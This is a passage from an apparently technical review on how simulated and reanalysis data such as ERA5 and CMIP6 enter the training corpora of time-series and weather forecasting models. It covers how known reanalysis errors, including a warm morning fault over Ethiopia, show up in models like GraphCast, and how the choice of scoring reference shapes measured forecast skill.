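Salesforce kept most of this material for the next version of the model. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 295 billion values, counting each variable separately. About 230 billion come from GIFT-Eval Pretrain, a version of LOTSA without the data that overlap with the GIFT-Eval forecasting benchmark. LOTSA has 231 billion values in total, so almost all of ERA5 and CMIP6 must still be there, and they would make up about 68 per cent of the new corpus. Another 63 billion values are weighted averages of up to four existing series, 1 billion are random curves from a statistical model, and about 1.5 billion are measurements from Salesforce's own computer systems.

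Switching from GIFT-Eval Pretrain to the new corpus, with the same architecture, also lowered the relative error on the benchmark from 0.93 to 0.85. Most of the added values were blends, so adding model-derived data can apparently improve a corpus. But the new corpus also included the training portions of the benchmark's own datasets, which probably explains part of the improvement.

Moirai 2.0 did comparatively poorly on the benchmark's nature tasks, which include weather records from Jena and the flow of the Saugeen River. Liu and colleagues suggest that the corpus may contain too few natural and environmental series, although weather data make up most of its values. The sampler may have given these data little weight. Training on coarse reanalysis and simulated weather may also be poor preparation for forecasting at a single weather station or river.

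Moirai 2.0 pairs each number with a second input that marks it as present or missing, and the training objective excludes missing targets. Values imputed before the data reached Salesforce count as present. The second input could also mark values as imputed if the source datasets identified them.

*This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) reports the synthetic share of the data used to train Toto, a forecasting model from the software-monitoring company Datadog. Of the 2.36 trillion time points, about 33 per cent were synthetic and 43 per cent were measurements of Datadog's own systems. The remaining 24 per cent or so came from public datasets, including GIFT-Eval Pretrain and series from WeatherBench, a machine-learning benchmark made from ERA5. "Synthetic" here covers only series that a program generated for training, so ERA5 and CMIP6 count as non-synthetic. When tuning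 the model, the developers considered synthetic shares from 0 to 75 per cent and judged them by forecasts of held-out Datadog measurements, so the best share for predicting the weather might be different.

Toto's data pipeline also discards the query text and group names that identify each Datadog metric, keeping only the numbers. It then has a 14 per cent chance of combining variables from Datadog, public and synthetic sources into one multivariate series. The same series can therefore contain a server's memory use, a temperature from ERA5 and a generated wave, with no mark to distinguish them.

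Datadog's test benchmark, BOOM, contains filled-in values. Cohen and colleagues describe it as consisting entirely of real-world data, and its series do come from working computer systems. However, they replace missing counts with zero, assuming that nothing happened, and for other missing measurements they interpolate linearly between the neighbouring values.

Secondary accounts of training data can be unreliable. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) put Datadog's measurements at about 75 per cent of Toto's corpus, but Toto's developers report 43 per cent. The review does show how widely LOTSA's contents have spread. Amazon's Chronos 2 uses data from GIFT-Eval Pretrain, although it learns the relationships between variables entirely from synthetic data. The corpus for Timer-S1, which has over a trillion time points, includes collections from LOTSA.

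File paths sometimes preserve the data's origin. *Time-300B*, Maple728's dataset on the data-sharing platform Hugging Face, keeps ERA5 in a folder named "nature". The same folder contains the CMIP6 simulations, although they are not records of nature in the usual sense. The subfolders have names such as "era5_1994" and "cmip6_1905", so a developer could still use the path to label each series.

### Simulations in a "real" reference corpus

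Researchers who use such a pool may treat all of it as real. Nagpal and colleagues compared synthetic and real time series as training data for forecasting models. As real data, they used a million windows of 1,024 time steps each from GIFT-Eval Pretrain. According to their inventory, 7.0 per cent of the windows came from six-hourly climate data, which in LOTSA means CMIP6. Another 7.6 per cent came from hourly climate data, almost all of it ERA5.

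The largest group, at 55.9 per cent, was hourly energy data from 20 datasets. LOTSA's two collections of building and electricity data contain exactly 20 hourly datasets, including Buildings-900K. The other 19 have about 22.7 million time points in total, enough for about 22,000 non-overlapping windows, but the group supplied 558,594 windows. Unless the windows overlapped heavily, Buildings-900K must have supplied more than nine-tenths of them. In that case, about two-thirds of the "real" corpus would be simulation or reanalysis.

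Nagpal and colleagues trained small versions of Moirai and of Chronos, an earlier Amazon model, on real data, synthetic data and blends of the two. They scored both models on GIFT-Eval, where lower is better. Moirai's error was 0.830 with the real corpus, 0.733 with an equal mixture of eleven synthetic generators, and 0.685, its best result, with three parts real data to one part synthetic. Chronos's error was 0.779 with the real corpus, 0.899 with the synthetic mixture, and 0.772 with an even blend of the two, too close to the real-corpus result to count as better.

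Nagpal and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can complement real data and that the best ratio depends on the model, which is sound advice for anyone training on this pool. But much of the experiment compared simple generated curves with detailed physical simulations, and it does not show how either would compare with a corpus of measurements.

### Weather models with several sources

Developers of weather models mix sources too, usually on purpose, because decades of ERA5 contain few examples of rare weather. Microsoft pretrained its model Aurora on reanalyses, operational analyses, forecasts and climate simulations. Aurora receives the grid, time and pressure levels of each field but no input that identifies the dataset. It can perhaps infer the source from clues such as resolution, but nothing in the training objective explicitly requires it to distinguish the sources. The developers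 of another model, ClimaX, trained it first on CMIP6 and then on ERA5, so the final updates to its weights came from the reanalysis. ClimaX also receives no label identifying the source.

NVIDIA's cBottle is an exception. It generates atmospheric states and was trained on both ERA5 and a high-resolution climate simulation. One of its inputs specifies the dataset, so a user can request a state in the style of either, although neither dataset consists of direct observations.

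### Status codes in official statistics

Official statistics have an older and more detailed system of labels. Statistical offices, central banks and international organisations exchange data in a standard called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), which provides a status code for each published figure. The code E marks an estimate, F a forecast and P a provisional value. The code I marks a value that a receiving organisation imputed to fill a gap in a country's reports.

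The code A stands for a normal value, and it is also the default when the sender specifies nothing. An A is therefore weak evidence that somebody measured the figure. The code also applies to the published figure as a whole, so a consumer price index can be marked A even though the office imputed some of the prices in it, such as the April price of the washing machine.

The United Nations database for the Sustainable Development Goals distinguishes two kinds of model-derived data. A figure is "estimated" if an international agency calculated it from national data on the same variable, such as surveys from other years. It is "modelled" if the agency had no data on that variable for the country and predicted it from other variables. Modelled figures carry a risk of circularity that estimates from earlier surveys of the same variable do not. For example, if an agency predicts access to clean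 water from national income, a learner that later relates the two may only recover the relationship the agency used.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) marks entries in its statistical database as official, estimated or imputed, among other categories. These flags are in a separate column, which disappears when an analyst rearranges the data into a table of countries by years. FAO's bulk downloads also include versions without the flags, and these versions are simpler to load into a program.

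None of these codes measures accuracy. An imputed figure can be closer to the truth than an official figure from a poor census.

### ERA5's uncertainty data and variable grades

ERA5 has a numerical counterpart to such flags. Besides the main reanalysis, ECMWF ran ten coarser versions of the assimilation, most with small random changes to the observations and the model, and publishes their spread at three-hourly resolution. A wide spread indicates that the observations left the state of the atmosphere uncertain at that place and time, but it does not reveal a bias that all ten versions share.

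WeatherBench, through which many machine-learning researchers first used ERA5, left out this information and provided only the main estimate, on coarser grids. LOTSA's ERA5 data came by a similar route, through the ClimateLearn software library, on a grid of 64 by 128 cells. Each cell is about 310 kilometres wide at the equator and covers roughly a hundred of ERA5's original cells. On a coast, one value can therefore average land temperatures that were corrected using thermometer readings and sea temperatures that were not. A later user cannot separate the two, even with ERA5's documentation.

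Written warnings get lost in the same way. Pangeo's *Raw datasets*, a list of weather and climate data for machine-learning researchers, advises care with ERA5's precipitation and wind data because they often do not closely match direct observations. A developer who gets ERA5 as one of the many datasets in LOTSA has no particular reason to look for this advice.

*Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning*, published in the Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society in April 2026, attributes such losses partly to a growing distance between the producers of these datasets and their users, who increasingly come from other fields. The essay warns that imprecise terms and thin documentation can lead to flawed models and to evaluations that do not realistically describe how a model performs against observations. It recommends using the word "reanalysis" more strictly and documenting the uncertainty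 of each variable when producing a dataset.

The essay recommends that producers revive the NCEP–NCAR letter grades. Grade A meant that observations strongly influenced a variable, as with winds high in the atmosphere. B meant that the model also had a strong influence, and C that the variable came from the model alone, as with precipitation. D marked fixed values from climatology. A developer could attach these grades to training data with almost no effort, for instance to exclude C variables from the targets or give them less weight.

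Labeling each ERA5 variable with a single letter would still be crude, because the influence of observations also differs between places and decades. ERA5's ensemble spread varies with place and time, so it could supplement the letters.

### Documentation forms and the European template

Standards for documenting datasets cover origin, but mainly for a dataset as a whole. Many machine-learning researchers publish new data with a datasheet, a questionnaire about how and why they made the dataset. One question is whether the data were directly observable, reported by people, or inferred from other data. "Model-based guesses" for a person's age are one example of inferred data. A follow-up question is whether anyone validated the reported or inferred data. Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, has optional fields for how the data were collected and how missing values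 were handled.

Information about a dataset's origin may not reach the model even when it is given honestly on such a form. The Buildings-900K paper states that the dataset's series are simulated, and Woo and colleagues repeat this in their appendix. But the tables listing LOTSA's contents have columns for domain, frequency and size and none for origin, and Moirai has no input for origin. A general description is also of little use for a dataset that mixes measured and imputed values, because a developer who wants to train or test on the measured ones needs each value to be marked.

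The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template's section on synthetic data covers data that AI models generated for the developer, such as an older model's answers used to train a new one. Publicly available datasets belong in another section, where the developer names the large ones. ERA5 and a collection of country statistics would appear there, and the developer would not have to mention that a physical model or an imputation formula produced many of the values. A model built only to forecast the weather would probably not need a summary, because it is not a general-purpose model.

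## Known reanalysis errors followed into trained weather models

Training data are rarely labeled with their origin, so researchers can use known errors to trace what a model learns from them. If they know where and when ERA5 is wrong, they can look for the same error in a model trained on it, or retrain the model on corrected data and compare the results. The best documented case concerns morning temperatures in Ethiopia.

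### The warm error over the Ethiopian Highlands

Christensen and colleagues found this fault by accident while studying the short-range errors of GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. The researchers ran a six-hour forecast from every ERA5 field at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC from 2014 to 2016, within GraphCast's training period. On about 7 per cent of days, the forecast for 06 UTC was up to 5 K colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 kilometres across, centred on Addis Ababa.

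ERA5 jumped from one day to the next while GraphCast's forecasts changed smoothly, although such a difference would normally count as a forecast error. ECMWF's operational analyses had the same jumps, but the physics-based background forecasts used to produce them did not. Cloud, rain, humidity, ground temperature and air temperature higher up were also normal on those days.

The cause was the reporting times of a group of Ethiopian stations. These stations often miss the 06 UTC report (9 am local time) and report at 09 UTC (noon) instead. ERA5's two-metre temperature scheme accepts these late reports but compares them with a background forecast for 06 UTC, so it treats three hours of morning warming as a forecast error. Usually the difference exceeds the 7.5 °C limit and the scheme discards the report. On days with a smaller daily temperature range, the difference can fall just below the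 limit, and the report then causes a large correction. A 03 UTC report is often available too, but the scheme uses the later one, so the error is always warm. Only 20 to 30 reports constrain an area of about 700 by 700 kilometres, so a few late ones can raise ERA5's temperature for the whole region.

Christensen and colleagues counted a field as faulty if GraphCast's forecast, averaged over a six-by-six-degree box, was more than 1.5 K colder than ERA5. In 2014–16, 7.2 per cent of the 06 UTC fields were faulty, with a typical error of about 3 K. The share was 8.0 per cent in 1980, 3.6 per cent in 1990, 0.5 per cent in 2000 and 2.7 per cent in 2010. At the other three hours it never exceeded 1.5 per cent.

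ERA5's ensemble spread gives little indication of this systematic error. On the 10% of days with the largest errors at Addis Ababa, the root-mean-square error was 3.0 K, using GraphCast as a proxy for the truth, but the ensemble spread was only 0.51 K. On the other days the spread was about 0.45 K.

### GraphCast's response to the fault

Christensen and colleagues suspected that the fault might have led GraphCast to predict slightly warmer mornings over Ethiopia on all days. After removing the faulty days, they found that its 06 UTC forecasts for the region were on average 0.14 K warmer than ERA5. This bias was at the 98.8th percentile of those in about 186,000 randomly placed land boxes of the same size. They described it as evidence that such models "partially internalise" errors, but because it was so small, they concluded that GraphCast had "largely ignored the error".

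A calculation not in Christensen and colleagues' paper suggests a different reading. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so the p times e rule applies if the faulty mornings cannot be predicted from the inputs. With 7 per cent of the targets too warm by 3 K, the expected shift is only 0.21 K. The share was probably lower over the whole training period. It averages 4.4 per cent across the five sampled periods, which gives a shift of 0.13 K.

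The measured bias of 0.14 K is therefore about what we would expect if the faulty targets had counted as much as the others. If GraphCast had learned to discount them, there should be no shift. GraphCast is also generally slightly too cold over land at 06 UTC. If the regional biases are roughly normally distributed, the published percentiles imply a typical bias of about −0.04 K. Ethiopia's bias is about 0.18 K warmer than that, which is still between the two predictions. The agreement could be partly luck, since the same percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.07 K across regions.

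The absence of 3 K jumps from GraphCast's forecasts does not show that it learned to correct for the fault, because a model reproduces jumps only to the extent that its inputs predict them. Christensen and colleagues point out that the fault is partly predictable, being more likely on days with a small daily temperature range, and they see a hint that GraphCast identified the inconsistency. This could be tested by comparing forecast errors on different kinds of morning. If the risk of a faulty field were 15 per cent on mornings that warm slowly and 3 per cent on others, a model that had learned this pattern would be, on average, 0.45 K too warm on the slow-warming mornings and 0.09 K too warm on the others. A model that corrected for the fault would show no such difference.

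Forecasts that start from a faulty field are better evidence. GraphCast's forecasts for 12 UTC were on average 0.045 K too cold over the region when they started from sound 06 UTC fields, and 0.15 K too cold when they started from faulty ones. Starting about 3 K too warm therefore made the forecasts only about 0.1 K colder.

This response fits the training data. A faulty field at 06 UTC almost always preceded a sound one at 12 UTC, so training rewarded forecasts that did not depend on the warm patch. The fault was also detectable from the inputs, because the air above the patch was not unusually warm. GraphCast may have learned to detect this mismatch, or it may give two-metre temperature little weight everywhere when predicting the next six hours. Adding an artificial warm patch to a region without the fault would help to distinguish these explanations. The fault may not account for all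 of the remaining 0.1 K, since the weather also differs between days with and without it.

The same fault apparently shifted the forecasts by about its average size when it was in the training targets, but it had little effect when it was in the inputs because it had no bearing on later fields.

Christensen and colleagues recommend that developers use ERA5's ensemble spread to give questionable analyses less weight in training. This works only if the spread reflects the fault, and the benefit here would be small because the spread is 0.51 K on faulty days and 0.45 K on normal days. If each target is weighted by the inverse of its squared spread, a faulty day still has 78 per cent of the weight of a normal day, and the expected shift falls only from 0.21 K to 0.17 K. If the spread had been 3 K on the faulty days, the shift would have fallen below 0.01 K.

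They also suggest using trained models to search for errors in reanalyses, as they did unintentionally here. This works for faults that come and go unpredictably. A model would reproduce a fault that occurred every morning, so its forecasts would agree with the reanalysis.

### Retraining on a corrected stratosphere

ERA5's lower stratosphere is also too cold from 2000 to 2006. ECMWF produced a corrected version for those years, called ERA5.1, so developers can train the same model on data with and without this error and compare the results.

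Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*, did this with FM-Cast, a model of the northern winter stratosphere. In a sudden stratospheric warming, the strong westerly winds around the pole break down within days and the polar stratosphere warms by up to 50 °C. FM-Cast predicts each day's fields from those of the two previous days. Tao and colleagues tested it on 18 major warmings between 1998 and 2024, training separate versions so that each was tested only on winters missing from its training data. They then replaced ERA5 with ERA5.1 for 2000–2006, retrained the model from scratch and repeated the tests.

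Retraining on the corrected data did not systematically improve the forecasts. For some events, the retrained model predicted a stronger polar vortex than the original model did, or a weaker or later breakdown. It also did no better on marginal events, in which the winds barely reverse.

There are several reasons to expect little improvement. The main score was the wind at 10 hPa. ERA5 and ERA5.1 are almost identical at that level, which is well above the lower stratosphere. The corrected years also made up only two to seven of the 37 or 38 training winters, depending on the version. And a model that predicts one day from the previous two learns mostly how the fields change, so an offset present in both the inputs and the target has little effect.

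Tao and colleagues suggest that mixing two versions of the reanalysis may have introduced jumps into the data. This is possible, but the original ERA5 already has a jump at the start of 2000, and ERA5.1 was meant to correct the bias that followed. Their other explanation, the small number of warmings, is more convincing. Each version of the model had only 21 to 23 warmings in its training data, so even a minor change in the data could alter individual forecasts. Retraining several times on the same data with different random starting weights would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

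The result is therefore weak evidence about whether FM-Cast had inherited the cold bias. Comparing the two versions' temperatures in the lower stratosphere, where the data differ, would test this more directly.

Some developers prevent a model from learning such jumps. ECMWF produced ERA5 in several streams, and the fields change slightly where one stream follows another. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports four such joins, including one at the start of 2000, in the training period for a version of ACE, a climate model from the research institute Ai2. The developers split the data at each join so that no training example has its input on one side and its target on the other. This removes the jump itself from the targets, but the data before and after it still have different biases.

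### A model trained on analyses it helped to produce

In both cases, the true state of the atmosphere is unknown. Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025), in *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, avoided this problem by treating ERA5 as the truth. They took values from it at 500 grid points on each level, added random noise, and used the results as observations. They could then measure exactly how far each reconstruction of the weather was from ERA5.

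Their baseline was SPEEDY, a simple physics-based model, which supplied the background forecasts for assimilating the observations. They then combined SPEEDY with a machine-learning component and trained three versions of this hybrid. The first was trained on the truth, the second on analyses made with SPEEDY, and the third on analyses made with the second version, so its training data already contained the output of a hybrid model. The training data covered 1981 to 2009, and the tests covered 2011. The table gives the change in analysis error compared with SPEEDY alone.

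| Variable | Trained on the truth | Trained on SPEEDY's analyses | Retrained on the hybrid's analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, upper troposphere | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| North–south wind, upper troposphere | −21.8% | −12.0% | −13% |
| Temperature, lowest level | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| Humidity, lowest level | −48.5% | −0.1% | +8.3% |
| Surface pressure | −93% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

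In the upper troposphere, training on imperfect analyses still gave about half of the possible improvement, and retraining added a little more. Near the ground, training gave almost no improvement, and retraining made the analyses worse. The largest local temperature errors were near the poles and over ice, where the hybrid already had problems. Retraining amplified these errors, especially the systematic part.

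Surface pressure is the clearest case of an inherited bias. SPEEDY's coarse grid smooths out mountains, so its surface is at the wrong height and its surface pressure is wrong by a nearly constant amount at each location. The average error was about 17.5 hPa in SPEEDY and in both hybrids trained on model-made analyses, but 1.3 hPa in the hybrid trained on the truth. Elliott and colleagues suggest correcting the bias during assimilation, which worked for SPEEDY in an earlier study.

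The ranking was different for forecasts. After one to three days, the hybrids trained on imperfect analyses had smaller errors for most variables than the one trained on the truth. Elliott and colleagues attribute this partly to smoother forecasts. A smooth field avoids the double penalty for putting a storm in slightly the wrong place, so it can have a lower root-mean-square error while representing the weather less realistically. They also suggest that analyses made with a model are more consistent with that model's behaviour. Under either explanation, a lower forecast error does not show that the training data were better.

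This experiment covers only one round of retraining with one simple model. The errors grew mainly where the first hybrid was biased and the observations did not correct it, not everywhere as a simple account of model collapse might suggest.

### Rain and storm intensity

Researchers can also use rain to separate inherited errors from new ones, because satellite data can replace the reanalysis as the training target. ERA5 calculates rain with simplified formulas for clouds and convection, and it has too much drizzle and too little heavy rain. Moreno and Durran (2026), in *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations*, trained two similar neural networks to calculate rain from the same 13 ERA5 variables, such as temperature, wind and water vapour. One was trained to match ERA5's rain, and the other to match IMERG, a NASA product that combines satellite measurements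 with rain gauges.

The first network reproduced ERA5's rain closely at all intensities, and its three-hourly totals had a correlation above 0.9 with ERA5's in most places. The second produced less drizzle. Over land, ERA5's rain peaks one to two hours earlier in the day than IMERG's, but the second network's peak was close to IMERG's. Both networks took the same inputs, ERA5's other variables, so the first network's errors in drizzle and timing must come mainly from its ERA5 target.

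The satellite data have errors too. Moreno and Durran checked both networks' sources against Stage IV, a separate radar and gauge dataset for the United States. In summer, IMERG agreed best with Stage IV, followed by the IMERG-trained network and then ERA5. In winter, ERA5 was slightly better than the other two. IMERG did poorly over the western mountains, and so did the network trained on it. Changing the training target from ERA5 to IMERG replaced one set of inherited errors with another, which was smaller in some seasons and regions.

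Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, made the same substitution in a full forecasting system. They started from the probabilistic version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecasting system, kept its architecture and training objective, and replaced only the ERA5 rain target with IMERG. Their model, Laxmi, reduced the excess of rain below 3 mm a day by 33 per cent. It captured 68 per cent of events above 50 mm a day, compared with about 30 per cent for the original AIFS.

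Replacing the target thus closed a little more than half of the gap in heavy rain. ERA5's rain cannot have caused the rest, because Laxmi did not learn from it, but errors in the other ERA5 variables may contribute. Laxmi produced no rain above 300 mm a day, while ECMWF's physics-based model captured about 10 per cent of the observed frequency. The scores somewhat favour Laxmi, because IMERG was both its training target and the reference. Schmitt and colleagues also note that IMERG has its own retrieval and calibration biases.

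The evidence is less clear for tropical cyclones. ERA5 underestimates their maximum winds, and so do many models trained on it. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) explains that part of the difference is a matter of definition, because ERA5 gives instantaneous winds on a grid, which do not directly match the intensities that storm agencies report.

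Google DeepMind trained two models, GenCast and FGN, on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger storms than ERA5. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that, for the cyclones of 2025, both models still predicted weaker winds and higher central pressures than the operational analyses, with distributions closer to ERA5's. But FGN forecast storm position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, so the problem was mostly with intensity.

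The weak storms could come from ERA5, but Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a resemblance to the pretraining data does not prove that the data caused it. In their separate test on earlier storms, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 underestimated even ERA5's peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, so part of its error did not come from ERA5. FourCastNet 3, an NVIDIA model also trained only on ERA5, had a smaller bias for forecasts up to about 150 hours ahead, so the size of the error depends on the model as well as the data. Training one architecture with and without ERA5, on otherwise identical data, would separate the two causes.

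Whatever its cause, the error seems fairly regular. *AIFS-TC* (2026) adds a simple machine-learning correction to AIFS and produces intensity forecasts competitive with those of the best operational systems. The original forecasts apparently contain much of the information about a storm's strength, even when their winds are too weak.

### Errors that are not in the reanalysis

Models trained on the same data can also develop different errors. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI climate models from the AIMIP project, which share a training period and an ERA5 training set. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014. The AI models' simulations ranged from a cooling of 0.28 K to a warming of 1.18 K, leaving out the most extreme 5 per cent at each end. Physics-based models ranged from 0.63 to 1.06 K. The shared training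 data alone cannot explain the wide spread between the AI models, and Baxter and colleagues point to differences in design, such as how each model treats the land surface.

Two of the models, both from the ArchesWeather family, had sudden jumps in land temperature that began in the stratosphere. These jumps occurred between 1981 and 1994, at different times in different simulations. ERA5 also has jumps, but at fixed dates, so the models' jumps are unlikely to be copies of them. Most of the AI models also produced regional wind trends that were too weak, although the correct trends were in their training data, so models trained on the same dataset can share an error that did not come from it.

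*Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) describes another shared error of this kind. The weather models FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather and the climate model ACE2 all produced winter land temperatures that were too cold, resembling those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the eastern United States, the lag was 20 to 25 years for the weather models and about 30 years for ACE2.

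| Model | Training years | Years predicted | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 1979–2015 | 2020–2025 | −0.35 K at 2 days, −0.45 K at 9 days |
| Pangu-Weather | 1979–2017 | 2020–2025 | −0.26 K at 2 days, −0.07 K at 9 days |
| ACE2 | 1940–1995, 2011–2019, 2021–2022 | 1996–2010 | −0.35 K |

A model trained mostly on colder decades could predict winters that are too cold even if ERA5 were perfectly accurate for every year. Landsberg and Barnes also measured this bias against ERA5. A constant error copied from ERA5 would largely cancel out, so the remaining bias must have another source.

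The biases are consistent with forecasts being pulled towards the average climate of the training data. For the hottest tenth of nine-day forecasts, FourCastNet was 0.91 K too cold and Pangu-Weather was 0.34 K too cold. For the coldest tenth, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu-Weather was 0.12 K too warm. The training data contained two to three times as many examples of comparable cold as of comparable heat. ACE2's bias was largest in cold weather, but the coldest winter temperatures had also warmed the most over its longer training period. Giving ACE2 the carbon dioxide concentration as an input was not enough to remove the bias.

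If forecasts drift towards the climate of the training data, the bias should usually grow with lead time, but Pangu-Weather's average bias was smaller after nine days than after two. The two weather models started from US weather service analyses instead of ERA5, and differences between those analyses and ERA5 may account for part of the bias.

This problem comes from a lack of data from a warmer climate, so correcting ERA5 would not help. Landsberg and Barnes mention climate simulations that extend into the future as one possible addition to the training data. These would cover the missing temperatures, but they are entirely model-derived, and a model trained on them could inherit their biases.

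## Weather models scored against and trained on direct observations

Scoring a model against ERA5, as Landsberg and Barnes did, cannot reveal errors the model learned from ERA5. Observations from weather stations, rain gauges and satellites provide a more independent check. Researchers have begun to score AI models against these observations, and some developers also train on them.

### How the reference changes the score

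Suppose ERA5 is always 1 K too warm in one region but otherwise correct. An AI model trained on it copies the bias and adds a random error of 1.5 K. A physics-based forecast has no bias and a random error of 1.2 K.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error against ERA5 | Root-mean-square error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 1.50 K | 1.80 K |
| Physics-based forecast | 1.56 K | 1.20 K |

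The AI model looks slightly better against ERA5, although the true error of the physics-based forecast is a third smaller.

To avoid this penalty, many comparisons score a physics-based forecast against its own centre's analysis and the AI model against ERA5, so the two scores measure error against different references. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) show in *HealDA* that small changes in scoring can shift apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours of lead time, so a four-day forecast can look as accurate as a three-day one. They equate a gain of 24 hours with about a decade of traditional model development.

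One cause is that a smooth analysis, with little small-scale detail, is easier to predict, since no forecast can place such detail correctly several days ahead. The developers of Huracan, a machine-learning system that produces both analyses and ensemble forecasts, scored it against its own analyses and ECMWF's ensemble against ECMWF's. Huracan matched or beat ECMWF's ensemble for most variables and lead times on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error from a single forecast to an ensemble. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues object that CRPS values are comparable only if the reference is the same. In their tests, scoring against a blurrier analysis improved the apparent skill by about a day, and the blurrier analysis usually belongs to the machine-learning system.

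An analysis also uses observations made after its nominal time. ERA5's field for 12 UTC draws on observations up to 21 UTC, so a forecast that starts from it benefits from up to nine hours of data that no forecaster would have had at 12 UTC. Differences in this look-ahead can shift error curves by 12 hours or more.

Scoring every model against ECMWF's operational analysis would not make the test independent, because that analysis shares observations and many components with ERA5. The two can therefore have the same errors, and the difference between them is probably smaller than ERA5's actual error.

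The problem also arises outside ERA5. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model with two outputs for satellite-based rain, one trained on NASA's IMERG and the other on PARDIG, an estimate by another AI model that predicts the readings of a radar in space. The IMERG output had the lower error when scored against IMERG, but did worse than the PARDIG output against American ground radar. The two did about equally well against rain gauges.

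The measured improvement over older global ensembles also depended on the reference. The PARDIG output reduced CRPS by up to 60 per cent when scored against IMERG, 30 per cent against the radar product and 10 per cent against gauges. Circularity explains only part of this difference, because the gauge test also used 24-hour totals instead of six-hour ones, and a gauge measures a single spot.

### Seven AI models over India

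Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven AI models during the South Asian monsoon: FourCastNet, its later variant FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, AIFS and GenCast. They compared forecasts of surface temperature and the two horizontal wind components for 2022 with readings from 458 India Meteorological Department stations. They also scored these forecasts against ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Separate tests used rain gauges and satellite images of cloud.

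Every model's errors were largest when measured against the stations, 15 to 45 per cent higher than against ERA5. Six of the seven models generally agreed best with ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on sixteen model-made datasets, agreed best with ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. GraphCast was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to the high-resolution forecasts after that. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri attribute this change to GraphCast's fine-tuning on five years of those forecasts.

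A station reading also differs from the average over its grid cell, so the gap of 15 to 45 per cent is not a measure of inherited bias. If a forecast is wrong by 2 K for the cell average and the station differs from that average by an independent 1.5 K, the error at the station is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 K, which is 25 per cent larger even if ERA5 is perfect.

This effect should matter less at longer lead times, as should a constant inherited bias. If the forecast error grows to 4 K, the same 1.5 K difference between spot and cell adds only 7 per cent to it. But in MAUSAM the gap widened, and after 15 days the errors against stations were about twice those against ERA5. Neither the difference between spot and cell nor a constant inherited bias explains the widening.

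No model was best for every variable. AIFS and Aurora had the lowest temperature errors at the stations, FourCastNet and GraphCast did best for east–west wind, and AIFS did best for north–south wind. AIFS was the most consistent overall. Rankings for one variable therefore do not reliably predict rankings for another, even within one country and one year.

The rain results are better evidence of inheritance. GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast produced distributions of rainfall close to ERA5's. They had more weak rain and less moderate and heavy rain than the 2024 gauges recorded, which is also a known fault of ERA5. Averaged over the season, GraphCast's and AIFS's rain agreed more closely with ERA5 than with the gauges, although ERA5 assimilates no rain measurements from India. The models had apparently learned ERA5's way of calculating rain along with the weather.

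The models were also slightly too wet overall. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri think the most likely reason is that the gauges record too little rain, because of wind, splashing and thin coverage. If so, the models' shortfall in heavy rain is larger than measured.

Some of the errors did not come from ERA5, and ERA5 is a good reference for finding them. In one-day forecasts from 15 July 2022, all seven models were 1 to 2 K colder than ERA5 over the Indo-Gangetic Plain and 1 to 2 K warmer over the Western Ghats.

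### Why AIMIP kept ERA5 as its reference

AIMIP compares eight AI climate models from six groups, which simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 with prescribed sea-surface temperatures. *AIMIP Phase 1* says it scores the models against ERA5 to be consistent with the training rules. Every model was trained on ERA5, and scoring them against the same dataset is meant to show how differences in design affect the results.

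Scoring models against ERA5 is sensible for comparing architectures. It works less well for rain, which is one of the requested outputs, and for trends, which are one of the main criteria. The organisers call both weak points of ERA5. A model that reproduced ERA5's excess drizzle would score better than one with realistic rain.

The organisers also included a physics-based model from the US weather agency NOAA. Unlike the AI models, it was not trained on ERA5, so the comparison favours the AI models wherever ERA5 is wrong. The AI models simulated the historical climate about as well as the NOAA model, but this result may overstate how close they are to the real atmosphere. The finding that some AI models showed weak warming depends less on the choice of reference, because their own training data contained the stronger trend.

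No observations or reanalysis exist for two further tests, in which the oceans were made 2 K and 4 K warmer. The organisers used physics-based climate models to judge whether the results were plausible. The AI models' predictions diverged.

### Observations as input, ERA5 as target

HealDA takes direct observations as input but learns to reproduce a reanalysis. It replaces the data-assimilation step with a neural network trained to match ERA5 using a single regression objective. The inputs are about ten million values from a 24-hour window, including satellite microwave measurements, weather balloons, aircraft, buoys and radio occultation, which infers the state of the air from how it bends signals from navigation satellites. The output is a global analysis of 74 fields on a grid of about one degree.

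Such a network can inherit bias even when its input includes observations. If the thermometers in a valley read 22 °C whenever ERA5 gives 19 °C, the network learns to subtract 3 K from the thermometer readings.

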